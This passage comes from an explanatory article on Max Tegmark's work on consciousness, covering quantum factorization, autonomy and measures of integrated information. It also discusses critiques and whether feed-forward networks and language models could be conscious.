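The diagonal entries have m = n, so their exponent is zero and they stay constant. Only the off-diagonal entries change, and decoherence removes them. Each part therefore settles into a static mixture of energy states. Tegmark called this the Quantum Zeno Paradox, after the quantum Zeno effect, in which strong enough coupling to the environment can stop a system from changing.

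The argument depends on some interaction remaining between the parts. If the interaction H₃ is exactly zero, there is no decoherence and the parts can keep changing, but an observer in one part could never perceive the other. The argument also depends on a large environment. In a finite environment the change eventually resumes, though Tegmark notes that the waiting time grows exponentially with the environment's size.

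Real objects are not maximally independent in this sense. A baseball's own Hamiltonian depends on its momentum, while the outside forces on it depend on its position, and no basis makes both diagonal. The procedure would therefore never select a baseball as an object.

### Autonomy

Tegmark addressed this problem by requiring autonomy, which he measures as the time the environment takes to disturb a system significantly, divided by the time the system takes to change by itself. He measures disturbance by the growth of the system's entropy. The time the system takes to change is roughly the time needed for an elementary operation such as flipping a bit, and it is shorter when the system's energy is more uncertain.

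Information processing requires more than fast change. A system changes fastest in an equal superposition of its lowest and highest energies, but it then only alternates between two states, like a single bit. Spreading the state evenly over all the energies slows the change by a factor of only about √3 and allows much more complex behaviour.

Tegmark's main example is an oscillator with 2^b evenly spaced energies, which b qubits can represent. It behaves like a particle moving around a ring of 2^b points. One more qubit serves as the environment and interacts with the particle in a way that depends on the particle's position. Each qubit added to the oscillator halves the time for change and, in his numerical calculations, roughly quadruples the time until disturbance once the system is fairly large. Autonomy therefore grows as 2^(3b), or eightfold per qubit, so ten more qubits increase it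 about a billionfold.

This works even if the interaction is strong, because the interaction destroys superpositions of widely separated positions, and the particle is always close to one definite position. The oscillator's own Hamiltonian keeps moving the particle around the ring. In the density matrix, the state is a small dot that slides along the diagonal, where decoherence has no effect. Similarly, about 10²⁵ air molecules hit a bowling ball every second, and a single hit is enough to destroy a superposition of positions more than about an atom's width apart. But the ball keeps rolling, because it was never in such a superposition.

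The factor of eight is specific to this example, in which the environment is only one qubit and the spacing between energies stays fixed. Because of the fixed spacing, each added qubit doubles the oscillator's range of energies, which need not happen in other systems. Tegmark expects exponential growth to be common, but he supports this with a general argument about the size of the dot, not a proof. The explanation of how an object can move freely despite strong interactions doesn't depend on the exact rate.

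It is less clear that autonomy can select the right factorization. Tegmark took a random Hamiltonian and a random initial state for two qubits and searched for the factorization that kept them most independent over a short period. In the one he found, their average entropy was only 0.0009 bits, so they were nearly independent. If almost any system has a factorization with nearly independent parts, at least for a while, then near-independence can't distinguish the familiar objects. Tegmark answered that his calculation left out the effect of observation on the state.

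### Which comes first, the state or the factorization?

Tegmark said that he had not solved the factorization problem. One difficulty is that the best factorization depends on the state. A clock is highly autonomous if one part of the factorization is the region of space that contains it, but a clock elsewhere would require a different region. If the clock is in a superposition of two distant places, no single factorization is best. Yet finding the states that are most robust against decoherence first requires a factorization. Tegmark concluded that the solution must include a way to identify observers and a rule for the factorization that each one perceives.

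Another difficulty is time. Evolution in time is a unitary transformation, so it is one of the changes of description that the search allows. If one chooses the best factorization anew at each moment, its changes can cancel the changes in the state, and time seems to stand still. If one chooses it only once, one moment becomes special, although the laws of physics are the same at all times. Some change in the factorization seems necessary, since the atoms of a wooden bowling ball were once scattered through the air as carbon dioxide and water. Tegmark suggested that observation resolves this problem, because an observer who learns something updates the state she uses to describe the world, and this update is not unitary. He therefore expected the emergence of time to be linked to consciousness.

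In *Consciousness and Physics from Scratch*, Hossenfelder found the timeless descriptions unsurprising. Physicists can always move the time evolution from the state to the operators that represent measurements without changing any prediction. The standstill therefore seems to result from considering the state without the measurements. Tegmark could reply that he doesn't have any measurements yet, because he is trying to derive them from ρ and H.

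### Starting from locality

Hossenfelder objected mainly that the search should start with locality, the principle that things directly affect only what is near them. She would first identify space and time as roughly the variables that make everything else look as local as possible, then build up particles and objects with standard methods. She also doubted that general properties of factorizations could explain why the world contains large, nearly classical objects. In her view, the existence of such objects depends on the particular Hamiltonian, including gravity and the force that confines quarks.

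Tegmark had also noticed that the Hamiltonian of particle physics is a sum of terms for each point in space, with direct connections only between neighbouring points, and that almost any other factorization would destroy this simplicity. He suggested that one could presumably infer three-dimensional space from the Hamiltonian's spectrum, the list of its energies. But he treated this as a hint about the principles that observers depend on, whereas Hossenfelder wanted to make it the starting point.

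In *Locality from the Spectrum*, Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) looked for factorizations in which only small groups of parts interact directly. Most Hamiltonians have no such factorization. For ten qubits, a Hamiltonian with interactions only between pairs has 436 adjustable numbers but must match 1,024 energies, so a random list of energies almost never fits.

They argue that a local factorization, if one exists, is almost always unique. They proved that if a single Hamiltonian in a given class has a unique local factorization, then almost all Hamiltonians in that class do. To find such examples, they generated 1,000 random Hamiltonians for short chains of qubits with identical interactions between neighbours. For each one, they searched for a different local Hamiltonian with the same energies but found none. This is strong evidence for short chains, but they only conjecture that the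 result holds for larger systems. There are exceptions, such as a standard model of a chain of magnets, which has several local descriptions.

The pattern of interactions would then give an approximate map of space, showing which parts are neighbours. However, finding the factorization seems impractical on an ordinary computer for all except the smallest systems. *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (2024) continues this approach and also argues that the energies are enough to identify the parts. It builds on earlier work that derived a preferred division into qubits and found it stable under small changes in the interactions.

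Stoica (2024), in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, argues that any method based only on the energies would produce infinitely many factorizations, not a unique one. To see the difficulty, suppose a factorization passes such a test, and let it evolve in time as a state does. The Hamiltonian H is unaffected by its own time evolution, so it looks the same in the new factorization, which must also pass the test.

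This is compatible with the earlier result, because Cotler and colleagues count two factorizations as equivalent if H has the same form in both. H may therefore determine which kinds of parts there are and how they interact, but not which of infinitely many equivalent sets of parts observers perceive. The choice matters once there is a state to describe, as it did for the Bell pair. If the parts evolve along with the state, nothing seems to change, which is the problem Tegmark had with time.

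### Starting from classical behaviour

Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, instead look for a division into a system and its environment in which the system behaves almost classically. The system should have states that become entangled with the environment only slowly, and a property such as position that stays predictable over time. They measure each requirement with an entropy and choose the factorization that minimizes the larger of the two entropies.

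They take the idea of sliding along the diagonal from Tegmark and cite his theorem as a reason not to simply minimize the interaction. In a worked example, they start with a factorization that behaves classically and scramble it by increasing amounts. The original has the lowest score, as they had hoped. But they fix the sizes of the system and the environment in advance, and they don't know whether the search is feasible in practice. They also choose new test states for each factorization, so the score seems to depend only on the form of H, and Stoica's ambiguity would remain.

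None of these methods requires a theory of consciousness. Cotler and colleagues do mention observers when they ask why people perceive the local factorization. They suggest that observers have to be localized and would not stay so for long without local interactions, but the same applies to a camera. Carroll and Singh's criteria apply equally well to inanimate objects such as rocks.

Tegmark could object that these methods assume the answer, since physicists look for local or classical behaviour because they perceive a world that behaves that way. A theory of observers could in principle explain why those criteria are the right ones, but Tegmark would have to derive locality from his principles. So far he has only suggested that the independence principle might explain it.

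## Measuring integration in processing, and Tegmark's claims about conscious AI

Tegmark responded to the quarter-bit limit by arguing that a conscious system must integrate its processing, not just the information it holds at one instant. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016), he compared ways to measure this integration. He set quantum mechanics aside and started from ordinary variables, such as bits or voltages.

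### One rule or two?

Suppose a system has two parts, A and B, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state for each present state. If neither part affects the other, the rule splits exactly into one rule for A and one for B. If they do affect each other, two separate rules can only approximate the system's rule, and φ is the error of this approximation for the cut between A and B. Φ is the value of φ at the "cruelest cut", the division into two parts that gives the smallest error.

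The measures differ in four choices:

| Choice | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| How to find the two separate rules | 5 | treat the other part's input as noise; pick the most accurate rules |
| Which states to compare | 4 | both times together; the future of one part |
| What to assume about the present state | 3 | unknown; known exactly |
| How to measure the error | 7 | number of bits lost; "earth mover's distance" |

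Combining the options gives 420 measures, but most are zero, undefined or identical to others. Tegmark rejected several more for obvious faults. For example, if one picks the most accurate rules separately for each known present state, φ is zero for every deterministic system. He also objected to treating all of a brain's states as equally likely, as IIT does, because typical neurons would then fire about half the time, which is more extreme than an epileptic seizure.

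One of the measures he recommended has a simple formula:

φM = I(A, B over both times) − I(A, B at the start).

The first term is the mutual information between the history of A and the history of B. The second subtracts the information the parts already shared at the start. Tegmark derived the formula by finding the two separate rules, one for each part, that lose the fewest bits. Each is the rule one would get by watching that part and ignoring the other.

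φM handles two earlier examples better than the state-based Φ did. Two matching coins that lie untouched in separate rooms share 1 bit over both times and 1 bit at the start, so φM is 0. Two switches that copy each other's previous position share nothing at the start, but each one's history determines the other's, so φM is 2 bits. The state-based Φ was 1 bit for the coins and 0 for the switches.

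Relabeling can't fully separate the switches either. When their positions match, nothing changes, and when they differ, the pair alternates between two states. Two independent bits can't behave like this, because if either one flips by itself, all four joint states change. A unitary transformation can't remove the integration either, as long as the same one applies before and after. This supports Tegmark's idea that processing can be integrated where a static state is not. It doesn't show how much integration would remain in a large system, and a description that changes at every step could still cancel the dynamics.

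φM has a weakness of its own. Suppose two bits are both off, and a single random event then either switches both on or leaves both off. φM is 1 bit, although no information has passed between them. Tegmark calls it debatable whether this should count, since the bits are at least linked by a shared influence.

### The measures that survived

Tegmark's conclusions recommend six measures and don't choose between them:

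| Measure | Depends on the present state | Zero if influence runs one way | Works for continuous quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| φM | no | no | yes |
| φM for a known state | yes | no | yes |
| φ2.5 | yes | yes | no |
| φ2.5′ | yes | yes | yes |
| φ2.5″ | yes | yes | yes |
| φ3.0, from IIT 3.0 | yes | yes | no |

The three versions of φ2.5 combine ideas from the second and third versions of IIT. Each calculates how much the rest of the system helps predict a part's future and how much it helps reconstruct the part's past, then takes the smaller number. They differ in how they find the separate rules. Tegmark notes that φ2.5 and φ2.5′ arguably measure how poor their approximations are, because both would be zero if they used the best available rules. φ2.5″ avoids this objection because it uses those rules.

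Krohn and Ostwald (2016), in *Computing Integrated Information*, object that Tegmark never arrives at Φ as IIT defines it for a whole system. In IIT 3.0, each subset of the system's elements has its own φ, and Φ measures how much of this collection is lost by cutting the system. In their example of three logic gates, six of the seven subsets have a positive φ, and the values add up to 1.667. The least damaging cut eliminates four of the six and leaves a total of 0.333, so Φ is 1.333 under their slightly simplified definition. Tegmark's Φ is closer to the φ of one subset.

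This objection is fair if the aim is to calculate what IIT identifies with consciousness. It matters less for Tegmark's integration principle, which requires only that a system not consist of nearly independent parts. IIT 4.0 also uses a value at a single cut, φₛ, to determine which systems are conscious.

### Making the calculation feasible

A system of b bits has 2^b states, and the transition rule assigns a probability to every pair of states. A 300-bit system has more states than there are particles in the universe. Tegmark therefore built on earlier work by Adam Barrett and Anil Seth to derive formulas for continuous variables that follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. These formulas require only a table of the correlations between the variables at two times, and the computation for each cut grows as the cube of the number of variables.

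The number of cuts still grows exponentially, so Tegmark added a shortcut for estimating the cruelest cut. It represents the system as a network, with an arrow for each influence, and deletes the weakest arrows until the largest connected piece contains about half the variables. The boundary of that piece is the estimated cut.

Tegmark tested the shortcut on 7,000 random systems of 16 variables, where he could also check all 12,870 cuts into equal halves. When the highest φ among these cuts was more than twice the lowest, the shortcut found the cruelest cut, the one with the lowest φ, 95% of the time. When the φ values were closer together, it typically overestimated Φ by up to 15%.

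Tegmark again left open how to compare cuts into equal and unequal parts. Krohn and Ostwald point out that a system with an odd number of elements cannot be split into equal halves. The speed-ups make it possible to estimate integration from brain recordings, but this measures the integration of the recorded signals, which may differ from that of the neurons producing them.

### Is a one-way system integrated?

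The choice among the six measures matters most for systems in which information flows only one way. For example, let A and B be independent fair coins. At the next step, B shows A's previous face, and A shows the result of a new toss.

The history of A consists of two independent tosses, so its entropy is 2 bits. The history of B consists of its own first toss and A's first toss, so its entropy is also 2 bits. Together they contain three independent tosses, or 3 bits. The histories therefore share 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit. The coins shared no information at the start, so φM is 1 bit.

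The φ2.5 measures give 0 because knowing B doesn't help predict A's next toss, which makes the smaller of the two numbers for A zero. IIT requires this result because, under the theory, a conscious system must affect itself. Tegmark gives the example of light-sensitive cells in the eye. If they affect the brain but the brain doesn't affect them, IIT counts them as part of the unconscious outside world.

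A feed-forward network is a longer version of the same example. Each layer affects the next and none affects an earlier one, so the network is integrated according to φM but not according to IIT.

### Zombies and one-way networks

In his April 2014 magazine article, Tegmark wrote that many deep-learning systems were "p-zombies" according to IIT. The term, short for "philosophical zombie", usually means a being physically identical to a person but without experience. Tegmark used it for a system that behaves like a person, and could pass a conversation test, but works differently inside and has no experience.

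His example was a Google network that had learned to detect cats in millions of video frames. He compared it to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. The cerebellum consists mainly of feed-forward circuits, and neuroscientists such as Christof Koch have concluded that it is not conscious. IIT researchers had also shown that many integrated systems could be replaced by feed-forward systems that do the same job. The feed-forward versions typically need far more resources, and Tegmark suggested that this may be why evolution favoured integrated brains.

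*Intelligence Without Consciousness: The Rise of the IIT Zombies* (2025) extends the claim to transformers, the networks behind current language models. It proves that feed-forward architectures have zero Φ under IIT 3.0.

These conclusions come from IIT and don't clearly follow from Tegmark's own principles. The parts of a feed-forward network are not nearly independent, since the later layers depend completely on the earlier ones. The independence principle may give a better reason to exclude such a network. In a network with ten layers, all activity comes from input that arrived within the last ten steps, so outside influences dominate its behaviour. Tegmark didn't make this argument, but it would reach the same result without IIT's requirement of influence in both directions.

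### A conscious computer in its own universe

One of Tegmark's claims about conscious AI comes from his work on autonomy. In the 2015 paper, he describes an ideal classical computer as almost perfectly autonomous, because its bits determine their own next state regardless of the environment. The factorization that groups those bits together is also sharply defined, because including even a little of the environment would greatly reduce the autonomy. Air molecules may disturb a particle in the environment 10¹⁵ times a second, while the computer's clock ticks 10⁹ times a second.

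Tegmark concluded that if researchers made such a computer conscious and then switched off its input devices, it would perceive itself as living in a separate universe, even though people outside could still read its internal state. A conscious quantum computer would be in a similar position until someone read out its result.

This claim concerns what a conscious computer would perceive, not whether computers can be conscious. The word "universe" may overstate the isolation, because a computer that had received input earlier could still have records of the outside world, much as a dreaming person dreams about familiar places.

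### Consciousness as something to maximize

Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, considered integrated information as a possible goal for a superintelligent machine. He worried that as a machine's understanding improved, it might discover that a goal such as "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" had no precise definition. Goals stated in purely physical terms would not have this problem. His examples included the computing capacity of the universe and the total amount of consciousness in it. He noted that Tononi equates consciousness with integrated information.

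Tegmark immediately called the goal of maximizing consciousness overly simplistic, because it would favour ten billion people in unbearable suffering over nine billion happy ones. He still thought that, on most reasonable definitions, a universe without consciousness has no meaning. But his later paper raises doubts about whether the goal is well defined, since a machine told to maximize integration would assign value to one-way networks if it used φM but no value if it used φ2.5.

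Tegmark developed the concern about meaning in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). He argued that if unconscious machines replaced humanity and spread through space, their achievements would be meaningless, however impressive, because nobody would experience them. He therefore considers it important to know which machines are conscious before people hand the future over to them.

### Pattern or hardware?

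*Life 3.0* also argues that consciousness is substrate-independent, meaning that it depends on the pattern of information processing and not on the material that carries it out. In the magazine article, Tegmark had compared it to a wave, which can cross a lake while the water molecules only bob up and down. The same equation describes the wave in any liquid. Similarly, a character in a computer game could not tell what kind of computer the game was running on.

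This is compatible with Tegmark's remarks about zombies. His view doesn't imply that behaving like a conscious being is enough to be conscious. A recurrent network and a feed-forward network can give the same answers while processing information in different patterns, so one could be conscious and the other not.

Tononi and his colleagues go further in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall, Albantakis and colleagues, 2024), which applies IIT to a small network of on-off units and to a simple computer that simulates it perfectly. The network formed one integrated system, whereas the computer's hardware broke up into small, weakly integrated systems. They argue that this result doesn't depend on what the computer simulates, so even a perfect simulation of a human brain on a conventional computer need not have the brain's experience. IIT allows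 for conscious machines, but their hardware would need suitable physical feedback.

If IIT is right, two systems can go through the same computation and give the same reports about their experience, even though only one of them has any. In that case, no conversation with a machine could settle whether it is conscious. Tegmark avoids that consequence for machines that run the same computation, but he has to explain what makes a physical process count as a particular computation. This is again the problem of identifying bits among moving particles, which he still listed as open in 2016.

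### Language models that read their own output

*AI and Consciousness* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems are already conscious, while the philosopher David Chalmers in 2023 gave about a 25% chance of conscious AI within a decade. Tegmark has been more cautious. On Lex Fridman's podcast in April 2023, he discussed the idea that recurrent networks might be conscious, unlike the feed-forward transformers in language models. In the interview *Max Tegmark Says Physics Just Swallowed AI*, he distinguishes intelligence, the ability to achieve goals, from consciousness, which is subjective experience.

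However, a language model is feed-forward only while it produces a single token (a word or piece of a word). It then adds the token to its input and runs again, so its output affects what it does next.

For IIT this loop makes little difference, because the chips have the same physical structure whether the program they run is feed-forward or recurrent. IIT's conclusion about conventional computers applies in both cases. The proof that transformers have zero Φ concerns the network as drawn in a diagram, so it would settle the matter only if someone built that network directly in hardware.

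If the pattern of processing is what matters, the loop can't be ignored. A model writing a long answer takes most of its input from its own earlier output, so the objection that outside input dominates is also weaker. But the late layers can send little information back to the early ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits. For a cut between the early and late layers, a measure such as φ2.5″ therefore can't average more than about 17 bits per step, while φM also counts the much larger flow of information forwards. On Tegmark's view, language models are not obviously zombies, but he has no agreed measure that would show they are integrated enough to be conscious.

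### Aaronson's logic gates

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson also described networks of gates that do only simple error-checking. IIT assigns these networks a huge Φ, as it does the idle grid of logic gates. The theory implies that a large enough device of either kind would be more conscious than a person, which Aaronson considered absurd enough to refute it.

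Tononi accepted the implication and compared the grid's experience to that of a person staring at a blank wall. He argued that grid-like areas at the back of the brain may give people their experience of space. His reply is consistent, but accepting it requires trusting the theory in cases where no one can check it independently.

As Tegmark noted in 2016, Aaronson's argument challenges the claim that integration is *sufficient* for consciousness. It doesn't affect the claim that integration is necessary. Tegmark compares his principles to the low compressibility of liquids, which every liquid must have but a brick has too. To refute the integration principle, one would need a conscious system with almost no integration. The human brain would be one if its integrated information were as low as the state-based calculations suggested, so the integration paradox is a more serious problem for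 Tegmark than Aaronson's grid.

Aaronson also argued that no theory of this kind can explain why consciousness exists, because one can always imagine beings with an enormous Φ and no experience. Tegmark doesn't try to explain why consciousness exists.

### Testing the theory on people

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an adversarial test of IIT and a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions in advance. As IIT predicted, areas at the back of the brain carried information about an image for as long as people saw it, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronization between those areas that IIT also predicted.

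Tegmark has proposed a more direct test. According to Video Highlight's summary of the interview, a scanner would record the magnetic fields of a person's brain, and a computer would use a theory of consciousness to predict from that data what the person is aware of. The person could then say whether the prediction was right. If the theory kept predicting that the person was aware of things they had not noticed, that would count strongly against it.

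Such a test works because people generally know what they are experiencing. It would be much harder to apply to a language model, which has learned from human writing how people describe their experiences and could produce similar descriptions whether or not it had experiences itself. A theory would first have to succeed with people, and researchers would then have to decide whether it applies to a machine's program or to its chips.
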